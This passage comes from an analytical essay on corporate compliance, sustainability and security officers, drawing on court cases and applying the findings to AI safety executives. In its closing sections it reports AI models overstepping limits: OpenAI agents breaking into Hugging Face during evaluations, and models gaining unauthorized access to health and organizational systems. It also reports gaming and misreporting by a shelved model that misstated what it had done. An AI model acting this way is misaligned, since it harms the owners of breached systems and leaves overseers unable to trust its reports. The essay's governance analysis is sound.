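This gives some support to Weinreb Group's explanation that fewer sustainability chiefs now report to the chief executive because the work has matured. But managers who are losing influence have a reason to describe the loss as success. Risi and Wickert guarded against this by asking for facts such as staff numbers and checking what companies had published. However, they chose people for the 24 follow-up interviews partly because earlier answers suggested that their roles were changing, so the study cannot show how common the decline is.

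It also measured how widely the practices had spread but not whether they worked. A purchasing department might send every supplier a questionnaire about child labor and never drop one because of the answers.

Because the work can move to other departments, the size of a specialist department is a poor measure of a company's commitment. Risi and Wickert suggest that a large department may be a cheap way to impress outsiders and avoid more expensive changes. A small one may mean that other departments have taken over the work or that nobody is doing it. To tell which, one could ask who now decides whether to drop a supplier, and whether that person has ever dropped one.

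### When the officer's aims drift

An officer can also keep the post but lose sight of its purpose. Grace Augustine's *We're Not Like Those Crazy Hippies* (2021) examines this among sustainability managers in higher education. Outside pressure had helped create their jobs, but their aims moved toward their employers'. The title quotes how they distinguished themselves from activists.

Dobbin and Sutton found a similar shift in American personnel departments, where managers came to justify antidiscrimination work as good for business. An officer can drift without being ordered to change course. Suppose a sustainability manager makes ten proposals in her first year, and her employer approves the five that save money and rejects the five that cost money. The next year she proposes eight that save money and two that don't, and the employer approves the eight. Her success rate has risen from 50%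 to 80%, but she has made fewer proposals that the employer didn't already want.

Counting approved proposals would suggest that she had gained influence. A better measure would be how many costly proposals she still makes and what happens to them. Even this can mislead, because an officer may sensibly start with easy savings to earn the trust she needs for a harder request later. The case for calling it drift is stronger if she still hasn't made that request after several years.

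The health physicists' methods carry the same risk, because an officer who depends on goodwill may hesitate to make unpopular demands. At Eastern, however, the health physicists continued to enforce the unpopular rule about doors, so being helpful did not stop them from making demands, at least on small matters.

### How influence builds up

These cases suggest that officers gain influence through four steps:

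1. **Early access to decisions.** The officer hears about a project while people can still change it cheaply.
2. **Knowledge of the work.** The officer learns how people really do the job, including which rules they find impossible to follow.
3. **Useful help.** The officer solves a problem for them, by doing a chore, answering a question or supplying a tool.
4. **A credible power to escalate.** Everyone knows that the officer can take a serious problem to someone with the authority to act.

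At Eastern, both safety groups saw research plans before work began and could report violations, so early access and formal power were not enough. Knowing what happened in the laboratories and being useful there seem to have made the difference for the health physicists.

The evidence on escalation is the least clear. The coordinators benefited from knowing that federal inspectors would return, but when the biosafety officers issued formal reprimands, researchers complained to managers, who then took work away from the officers. Escalation may work best as a threat that officers seldom have to carry out. None of the studies tested this by comparing similar officers with and without the power to escalate.

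The studies also do not show that a chief officer could use these methods across a large company. The health physicists looked after well over 100 laboratories, which at two visits each per month comes to more than 200 visits. More than a third of the social responsibility managers whom Risi and Wickert interviewed had teams of one to three people and no budget of their own. To match the health physicists, each member of a three-person team would have to make more than three visits every working day, leaving no time for other work.

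## When officers are prosecuted: what the court cases show

An officer who could be fined or sent to prison over the company's wrongdoing has a strong reason to object to it. The Sentencing Guidelines reward the company and not the officer, so they don't provide that reason. But American authorities have brought cases against officers personally. Two of these cases, against the security chiefs of Uber and SolarWinds, were mainly about misleading outsiders. Another, against the compliance chief of the money transfer company MoneyGram, was about a program that failed to stop fraud.

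An officer can tell the truth even with no budget or authority, but stopping fraud takes staff, money and cooperation from managers who may not want to give it. The threat of prosecution may therefore deter officers from lying but do little to strengthen weak programs.

### Uber: hiding a breach from investigators

In 2014 a hacker stole data on tens of thousands of Uber drivers, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began to investigate the company's security. Uber hired Joseph Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, as its security chief the next year. He helped Uber respond to the investigation and testified under oath in November 2016.

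Ten days later, Sullivan learned that hackers had got in again through the same weakness, according to *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years’ Probation* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California). This time they took records on about 57 million users and drivers. Sullivan told a subordinate that they "can't let this get out".

In her opinion for the federal appeals court in *USA v. Sullivan*, Judge McKeown (2025) describes what followed. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty program, which normally rewards researchers who report security flaws. In return, they agreed to delete the data and signed a non-disclosure agreement. Sullivan had helped draft the agreement, which left out that they had downloaded anything. He told the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, but not the general counsel. He also approved new statements to the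 FTC that Uber encrypted its stored data, although the breach had shown that some of it was unencrypted. When a new chief executive took over in 2017, Sullivan told him that the hackers had downloaded no data. The new chief executive found out the truth, fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach.

In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, the crime of knowing about a felony and concealing it. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, but Judge William Orrick sentenced him to three years' probation, a $50,000 fine and 200 hours of community service. Axios' *Ex-Uber security chief gets probation for concealing 2016 data breach* (2023) calls the case probably the first criminal prosecution of a security executive for mishandling a breach.

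The appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025 and refused to rehear the case that November. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026) shows that the justices declined to hear the case on June 29, 2026, so the conviction stands.

Sullivan argued on appeal that he had no personal duty to tell the FTC about the breach. The judges did not decide whether an officer without such a duty can commit obstruction just by staying silent. Both sides accepted that Uber had a duty to disclose the breach, and the judges were certain the jury had found that Sullivan willfully caused Uber to violate it. They also rejected his argument that telling Kalanick cleared him. An officer who helps hide something from investigators therefore can't rely on having told the boss as a defense. The ruling gives much less guidance on an officer who reports a breach to the chief executive, takes no part in a cover-up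 and never learns that the company kept it secret.

### SolarWinds: what a security chief tells investors

SolarWinds sells software that companies and government agencies use to manage their networks. In December 2020 it disclosed that hackers had hidden malicious code in its software updates. The US government later linked the hackers to Russian intelligence. In October 2023 the SEC sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown.

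The SEC alleged that SolarWinds and Brown had defrauded investors by overstating the company's security and playing down weaknesses they knew about. Much of the case concerned a statement on the SolarWinds website describing strong password rules and limits on who could reach which systems. The SEC contrasted this with internal documents, including presentations in which Brown had warned that important assets were vulnerable. It also claimed that the company's poor security broke a law on internal accounting controls.

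Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case in July 2024. He rejected the accounting-controls claim, which came closest to punishing bad security itself, because he found that the law covers financial records and not cybersecurity in general. He also ruled that the SEC had not adequately shown that the company's first reports of the attack were misleading. But he let the fraud claims over the website statement continue against both the company and Brown.

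The parties told the judge in July 2025 that they had agreed to settle in principle, but they never completed the settlement, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SolarWinds Dismissed* (2025). That November, the SEC dropped the case "with prejudice", so it cannot sue the defendants again over the same conduct (*Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases*, 2025). Neither defendant paid a penalty, and both gave up any claim to recover their legal costs from the government.

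The dismissal ended the SEC's case against Brown, but no court decided whether the website statement was fraudulent. Other defendants can still cite Engelmayer's ruling, although other judges don't have to follow it. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) says that the decision "does not necessarily reflect" its position on any other case. A later SEC could sue another security chief on the theory that survived in 2024.

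### MoneyGram: power that the compliance chief did not use

Thomas Haider was MoneyGram's compliance chief from 2003 to 2008. Fraudsters were tricking people into sending them money through the company, and some of the outlets that paid it out took part in the fraud. In April 2007 the fraud department sent Haider and other senior managers an analysis of 49 Canadian outlets, which accounted for about 58% of all reported fraud on transfers to Canada over six months. One man owned or ran four of them. Customers had filed 150 fraud reports about those four, with losses of more than $300,000.

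The fraud department recommended cutting off a number of these outlets. It had also proposed a general policy on high-risk outlets, but the sales department objected and MoneyGram never adopted it. Haider had the final authority to terminate outlets, according to *Acting Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Settlement Of Bank Secrecy Act Suit*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. Faced with resistance from sales, he did not terminate the vast majority of the 49.

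The Bank Secrecy Act requires financial institutions to run an anti-money-laundering program and to report suspicious transactions. In December 2014 the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) imposed a $1 million penalty on Haider for willfully failing to ensure that MoneyGram did either. He argued that the duty to have a program falls on institutions, not their employees.

In *U.S. Department of the Treasury v. Thomas E. Haider* (2016), the judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota disagreed, because another part of the Act allows penalties against officers and employees who willfully violate it. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Former Chief Compliance Officer Can Be Held Personally Liable for AML Violations* (2016), took this to mean that a compliance officer can be liable for failing to prevent the institution's own willful violations. But the judge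 decided only that the case could go ahead and did not rule on whether Haider had broken the law.

Haider settled in May 2017, paying $250,000, accepting a three-year ban from compliance work at money transmitters and admitting the conduct described above. Crowell & Moring's *A $250,000 Settlement with FinCEN Puts AML Compliance Officers in the Cross-Hairs* (2017) says the penalty appeared to be FinCEN's largest against an individual. In 2012, MoneyGram had agreed to forfeit $100 million.

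Haider had detailed warnings and, on paper, the authority to close outlets, so this wasn't simply a case of an honest officer whose program failed. But the law firm Sidley (2017) quotes an admission that the policy failed because it "was not approved by MoneyGram's Sales Department", which suggests that sales had a veto in practice. It is unclear from the settlement whether the chief executive would have supported Haider if he had closed the outlets anyway.

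The case also gives officers who already have stop authority more reason to use it, because the government held Haider responsible partly for not using his. For the same reason, an officer negotiating a new job may prefer not to have that authority.

### A reason to refuse

The main argument for personal liability is that it strengthens an officer's position inside the company. A compliance chief can tell the head of sales that she could be fined and banned from her profession if the outlets stay open. This threat is credible even if the chief executive usually sides with sales, because the compliance chief herself has something to lose. The Record's *Ex-Uber CSO given three-year probation sentence, avoids prison after guilty verdict* reports that the prosecutor at Sullivan's sentencing said a prison term would teach security chiefs to "do what the law required" instead of "what the company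 wanted".

Sullivan's lawyer told the judge that the case had already led companies to change their policies to "err on the side of disclosure". If so, prosecuting one officer changed conduct at many firms. But the lawyer was arguing that a prison sentence wasn't needed to influence other companies, so he had a strong motive to say this. Data on how quickly companies disclosed breaches before and after the 2022 verdict would be better evidence, though new disclosure rules introduced soon afterwards could also explain any change.

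A study of New England banks from 1867 to 1880 provides a cleaner test of whether liability makes people more careful. Bank managers could then lose personal wealth if their bank failed, but changes in the law had protected the property of newly married women from their husbands' creditors. A banker who married after these changes therefore had less to lose than one who married before them. Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran report in a 2021 article that banks run by the less exposed men took more risks and lost more capital and deposits in the depression of the 1870s.

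The date of a banker's wedding is unlikely to depend on how he planned to run the bank, so comparing bankers by wedding date gives stronger evidence than comparing cautious banks with reckless ones. But these men made the lending decisions themselves, and their losses followed directly from the bank's failure. A specialist officer often can't make such decisions, and the penalty may come years later, as it did for Haider, who settled ten years after he received the list of outlets.

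### Reasons to leave, or to write everything down

Opponents argue that liability will drive away the people companies most need. Suppose a well-funded company has a 4% chance of a serious security failure each year and a badly funded one has a 10% chance. An officer who stays for five years has about an 18% chance of a failure at the first company and a 41% chance at the second. If she would be liable for any failure, she has good reason to choose the first. The second company may then have to hire someone who doesn't understand the risk or doesn't mind it.

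Something similar seems to have happened with company directors in India. S. Lakshmi Naaraayanan and Kasper Meisner Nielsen found in 2021 that a law increasing directors' personal liability made people less willing to serve as independent directors, particularly at companies with more legal and regulatory risk. The effect on officers may be smaller, because it is easier for an independent director to give up a part-time seat than for a security chief to give up a career.

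Much of the evidence on officers themselves is about how they feel. Orrick received 186 letters before he sentenced Sullivan, and more than 50 security chiefs signed at least one of them. Many of the letter writers said they feared prosecution for doing their jobs. In a 2024 survey of 1,600 security chiefs by Proofpoint, a company that sells security software, 66% were concerned about personal liability and 72% would not join a company that didn't offer them liability insurance.

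Officers' fear of liability does little to show which of the two arguments is right, because both predict it. Liability gives officers a reason to refuse only if they worry about it. An officer who reports worry in a survey may later resign, or she may use the worry to win a bigger budget. The people who wrote to the judge on Sullivan's behalf were also not representative of the profession, and survey respondents have no reason to play down a risk that might justify better insurance.

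Orrick thought that the letter writers had misunderstood the case, which was about concealment, not difficult decisions during a breach. But an officer who wrongly believes that an honest mistake could lead to prison may still quit. Researchers could test this by comparing turnover among security chiefs at listed and private companies before and after the SEC sued Brown. Both groups had already seen Sullivan's conviction, but Brown's case was about statements to investors, so it should have worried chiefs at listed companies more.

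Liability can also lead officers to file reports just to protect themselves. FinCEN could seek $25,000 from Haider for each suspicious transaction that MoneyGram failed to report on time. If a report costs $100 to prepare, an officer who had to pay for both the report and any penalty would save money on average by filing whenever the chance of a penalty exceeded 0.4%, even if the transaction was almost certainly innocent. The economist Előd Takáts argued in 2011 that large fines for missing reports can leave investigators with too many useless reports.

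The SolarWinds case, by contrast, gives officers a reason to write less. The SEC used Brown's internal warnings as evidence that he knew the public statement was wrong. Officers who conclude that warnings are dangerous may stop putting them in writing, which would leave the board less informed. Correcting the public statement is safer, but the marketing department may control the website.

Insurance weakens some of these effects. Directors' and officers' policies typically cover legal fees and some settlements, but not deliberate fraud established in court. They can therefore make people more willing to take a job in which they might honestly fail, without protecting officers who lie. But if an insurer or employer pays the whole cost of a failed program, the officer has much less reason to fight for a better one.

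### Who else should be liable?

Punishing the specialist officer may let more powerful people avoid blame. Orrick called Kalanick "at least as culpable as Mr. Sullivan" and asked why prosecutors had not charged him, but the prosecutor declined to answer. Haider's settlement likewise imposed nothing on the sales managers who had resisted closing the outlets. If a company knows that the government will pursue the compliance chief, it may even find the post useful for deflecting blame.

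Britain's Senior Managers Regime tries to prevent this by giving duties to executives across a financial firm. It began with banks in 2016 and later covered insurers and most other financial firms. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, regulators can penalize the manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. Regulators have to prove that failure, because Parliament dropped an earlier plan that would have made managers prove they had taken reasonable steps.

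Under such a regime, MoneyGram's head of sales might have had to explain why the outlets stayed open. In 2023 regulators fined Carlos Abarca, the former information chief of the bank TSB, £81,620 because he had not made sure that a supplier was ready for a 2018 computer migration, which locked many customers out of their accounts. They fined the executive who ran the systems rather than a compliance or risk officer who had to check his work. Managers must also pay such fines themselves, because British rules stop firms from paying them or insuring staff against them.

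The Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators that run the regime, evaluated it in 2020. About 95% of the firms it surveyed said the regime had improved individual behavior. This is encouraging, but the firms were answering a regulator about its own rules, as European data protection officers did. Firms can check in their own documents whether executives' responsibilities became clearer, so their answers are better evidence of that than of customers suffering less misconduct.

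The regime began covering banks in 2016 and investment and lending firms in December 2019, so researchers could compare customer complaints at banks after 2016 with complaints at the firms that joined later. But banks were still changing their practices after earlier scandals, so complaints at the two groups might have followed different trends even without the regime.

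## What the findings imply for safety executives at AI companies

Some AI companies have a senior manager whose job is to keep their systems from doing serious harm. OpenAI has a head of safety systems. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that applied until early 2026 committed the company to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer. Like other specialist officers, these executives may have to persuade the people who build and sell the product.

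The table lists nine conditions that might help safety executives succeed. "Untested" means that a condition is plausible but research on other officers has not isolated its effect.

| Condition | Evidence from other officers | What to look for at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment by top management | Moderate. Weaver and colleagues found more practices that affect everyday decisions where executives cared about ethics, but relied on firms' own answers. | Executives who lose part of their bonus if the company misses a safety target |
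| Outside enforcement | Moderate. Kanashiro and Rivera linked sustainability chiefs to better environmental performance where regulation was strict. | A regulator who can demand records, come back and impose fines |
| Rank and reporting line | Weak. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid found higher share returns in the crisis at banks whose risk chief reported to the board. | Who sets the executive's pay, and whether she can meet the board without her boss |
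| Assigned responsibility with staff | Moderate, and the best supported of the nine. Kalev and colleagues found more women and Black managers after employers hired full-time diversity staff. | A named person, and how many staff and how much computing power that person controls |
| Stop authority | Untested. Ellul and Yerramilli linked powerful risk chiefs to smaller extreme losses, but did not measure whether the chiefs could veto a trade. | A dated case in which the executive refused and the launch stopped |
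| Early access to decisions | Untested. Both safety groups in Huising's study saw research plans in advance, but only one kept control of its work. | The date of the safety review, compared with the start of training and the launch |
| Expertise | Mixed. Peters and colleagues found worse ratings after companies with poor records hired non-experts, but not at companies with good records. | Earlier technical work on the danger in question |
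| Protection from dismissal | Untested. German privacy officers told Bamberger and Mulligan that they valued it, but they had it for years before they gained much influence. | A rule that only the board can dismiss the executive |
| An outcome others can measure | Untested for officers. Loaiza and Probst found no clear fall in emissions where chief executives' bonuses mostly depended on unverifiable criteria. | Tests by outsiders, with a limit that the company published beforehand |

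These conditions tend to occur together at companies whose chief executives already worry about safety, so selection bias is a problem here too. A company that has only created the post meets none of the conditions, and the bank studies suggest that the existence of the post is a poor guide to the officer's power.

### What AI ethics and safety staff report

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies, around the time ChatGPT appeared. Coworkers usually welcomed the ethics staff, but the staff had no authority to require changes before a launch. Product managers controlled the time and money. Teams often asked for a review only after they had trained a model, when any change would delay the launch. Engineers who tried a tool for measuring bias wanted to know what score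 to aim for, 80% or 85%, but there was often no legal standard to go by.

Frequent reorganizations broke up the working relationships that ethics staff depended on. One intern had three bosses in three months. A man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to have to tell a team to cancel a launch, and he had no protection if he did.

The interviewees had titles such as researcher, engineer and program manager. The study therefore covers staff who lack rank and the authority to stop a product, and it can't establish whether having either would help. A few interviewees described companies where every product had to go through an early assessment and a committee had to approve the sensitive ones. They mostly liked this arrangement, but Ali and colleagues did not check whether it led to more product changes. The sample may also be unusual, since the researchers contacted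 more than 150 people and many refused, some because they had signed confidentiality agreements.

Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible-AI or AI ethics team at their company. Six replies are far too few for an estimate, but the engineers in Waldman's study had also seldom met a privacy specialist.

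More recent research suggests that such jobs have become more common but not much better supported. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies from 2019 to August 2025. In the early studies, individual advocates tested for bias informally, sometimes after a public incident. Studies since 2023 more often describe regular procedures and specialist engineers, designers and policy analysts. But more than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies give this work lower priority than other AI development. Staff often have to fit their tests into a product team's timetable, so they have time only for superficial ones.

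Citing regulation was one of the more effective ways to get resources. Staff pointed to the GDPR and the European Union's newer AI law when talking to managers who might otherwise have treated ethics as optional. Kanashiro and Rivera thought strict rules helped sustainability chiefs in the same way, and these staff describe using the argument themselves.

The review is much better evidence about obstacles than about remedies. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Most of the work the studies describe concerns fairness, transparency or privacy rather than catastrophic harm, and the specialist roles the review lists are below the executive level. Five of the nine reviewers work for Microsoft, which develops AI, though their findings are unflattering to the industry.

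A recent resignation suggests that staff who work on severe risks also run short of time. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, quit in autumn 2026. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule, and said it rushed from one launch to the next with too little room for care. OpenAI said it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Robinson is one former employee, and people who stayed may disagree with him.

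### OpenAI moves its safety teams

In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as head of preparedness, a post that covers the most severe risks. OpenAI had advertised the job at $550,000 a year plus shares. The chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would work "very closely" with Scandinaro on changes across the company, according to Mint's *'Things to move fast': Sam Altman hires ex- Anthropic engineer*. Scandinaro thus appeared to have relevant experience and the chief executive's support.

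In July OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, a vice president who became responsible for both research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. His successor, Saachi Jain, reports to Glaese and is the third person to hold the post since 2024. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) quotes the chief research officer, Mark Chen, saying safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in launch decisions.

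The tradeoff is similar to having a security chief report to the information chief. Safety staff may be closer to the work, but their boss is now also responsible for research and may have to choose between proceeding with a new model and heeding a warning about it.

The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this and said the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle the separate subjects. This could bring expertise closer to the work, as happened when social responsibility managers trained other departments, or it could leave nobody considering the dangers as a whole.

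The reorganization can't show whether reporting lines affect conduct, because any later change could be a response to a break-in that OpenAI learned about in the same month. AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) in OpenAI's own evaluations had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

### OpenAI shelves a model

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond the task it was allowed to do. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

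Not releasing a model is a change in conduct, and most of the direct research on AI staff doesn't measure changes in conduct. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that such a decision is unusual for a major developer. It is harder to say who or what caused the decision.

Jain explained the decision in public but may not have made it. OpenAI's public statements do not describe Jain refusing a launch that a product executive wanted, so they do not show that the head of safety had the authority to stop one.

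Altman may have made the decision himself. He had endorsed calls for slower AI development earlier that month, so launching a model with worse safety results would have been embarrassing. Outside pressure had been growing since the Hugging Face break-in, and another OpenAI model had accessed an Australian health system database. These causes can also combine, because a head of safety can argue more forcefully when the company is already in trouble.

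OpenAI may also have given up less than it seems by shelving this model. It had introduced two other models the week before and said more would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. GPT-6.1 Astra was supposed to handle complex tasks with little supervision, and customers have little use for an assistant that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. A model that customers would love but safety staff thought was dangerous would be a better test of the safety function.

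Outside pressure is probably the best-supported of these explanations, because OpenAI faced so much of it at the time. The internal tests also mattered, since they gave the company a specific reason to stop. OpenAI's safety work can therefore most safely be credited with finding the problem. The rest would be easier to judge if OpenAI had published a limit for deceptive behavior before it ran the tests, because outsiders could then check whether it had applied the same standard to earlier models.

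### Anthropic rewrites its policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required the company to adopt stricter safeguards if a model could do something especially dangerous, such as help someone make a biological weapon. The company replaced much of the policy in February 2026.

Anthropic's post *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from a more ambitious list that it recommends for the whole industry. It also introduces a published roadmap of nonbinding safety goals, on which the company will grade itself.

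Anthropic's three main reasons were that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger level, that the American government had turned its attention to competitiveness, and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. On the last point, the post cites a RAND report that called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

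Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. Jared Kaplan, who became Responsible Scaling Officer that October, was a co-founder of the company and its chief science officer. He therefore met the conditions of rank, expertise and early access better than most officers in earlier studies, but he also had to judge the risks of research he helped to lead.

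None of this shows how Kaplan's official role affected the rewrite. Anthropic presents the rewrite as the company's decision, so Kaplan may have proposed it or wanted something stricter. If the company's explanation is accurate, outside conditions mattered most, and they led Anthropic to promise less. But a company that simply wanted more freedom to compete could have given the same explanation.

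The rewrite is also mixed evidence for the idea that public promises pull a company toward its ideals. After two and a half years, Anthropic changed some promises rather than try to meet them alone. However, it credits the old policy with pushing it to build filters that block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. This is Anthropic's judgment of its own policy, but the filters are a product change that outsiders can test.

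Some of the new rules give other people a say. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose directors, must approve a risk report in certain cases, such as when Anthropic decides to go ahead partly because its model would add little to the danger from rivals' models. In a March 2026 update, Anthropic expanded its channels for employees to report violations, and in April it gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports. The Trust's powers would be more convincing if it used them against management's wishes.

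### Why AI companies are harder to compare

Very few companies build the most advanced AI models. Suppose there are six, and three have a powerful safety executive. Even if those three had the three best safety records, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20. The companies also differ in ways that affect both their safety records and their choice of executives. For example, former OpenAI employees who worried about safety founded Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*, so comparing the two companies would partly measure their founders' priorities.

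The most serious harms are also rare, which makes them a poor measure of what an executive achieves. Suppose each of the six companies has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, and a powerful safety executive halves it. Over ten years, the chance of no disaster at any of the companies would be about 55% without such executives and 74% with them, so a decade without a disaster would be only weak evidence that the executives had reduced the risk.

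Researchers could study smaller incidents instead, but no public register of them compares with the Toxics Release Inventory. Much of what outsiders know comes from the companies. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that after OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. A company that hadn't searched would have had nothing to report, so a better safety executive, like a better security chief, may produce a worse-looking record.

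Evidence about AI models may also arrive too late, because the models usually change faster than the factories a sustainability chief oversees. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of whether AI helps people with biological work, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended, and the results were ambiguous.

People also disagree about what a safety executive should achieve. They can agree on how to measure a tonne of solvent, but experts differ on how much risk from AI is acceptable and whether a careful company should slow down or try to stay ahead of less careful ones. An AI safety executive who aims to release models as fast as a risk limit allows could increase the danger, especially if the limit is wrong. Some bank risk chiefs may have increased their banks' risk in a similar way.

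Staff may also adjust the goal to win support. One ethics worker whom Ali and colleagues interviewed rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and told product teams that she was there to help them make a better product. This probably makes teams more willing to listen to her, but it is less useful when the safest choice is not to build the product.

### Why some things are easier to observe

Safety executives at AI companies are in some ways easier to study than other specialist officers. Major model releases are public and dated, but outsiders might never learn that a sustainability chief had persuaded a plant manager not to expand. Researchers can also test a released model themselves, whereas they would need permission to install a meter in a factory.

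Safety staff at AI companies may also be able to do some of the work themselves, such as building a filter that blocks dangerous requests. Researchers could test the filter's effect by switching it on and off. This would show whether the filter works, but not whether the company would have built it under another executive.

However, a release is only the last of many decisions. OpenAI's agents did their damage during internal training and testing, before any release. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorized network traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. The power to veto launches would not have let an executive stop the damage, and even an executive who could stop training would first have needed to know what the traffic meant.

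Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies publish who made each important decision, when the arrangement took effect, and a number that others can check. They also want evidence that someone has used the power to stop a system, or has tested that power in front of independent observers. Until they have that evidence, they regard the power as "a claim, not a fact". They would rather count decisions that changed after a challenge than stops, since an executive who is consulted early may seldom need to stop anything. Nobody has yet tested this proposal, and a company could inflate the count by recording trivial changes.

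Model releases could provide a stricter test. For every major model, a company would publish its safety limits before testing, and outside testers would record whether the model met them. Researchers could then see how often companies released models that had failed, and whether this happened less often where the safety executive could refuse a launch. They would also need to know about models that companies dropped without announcing, because otherwise the data would omit the executive's most successful refusals.
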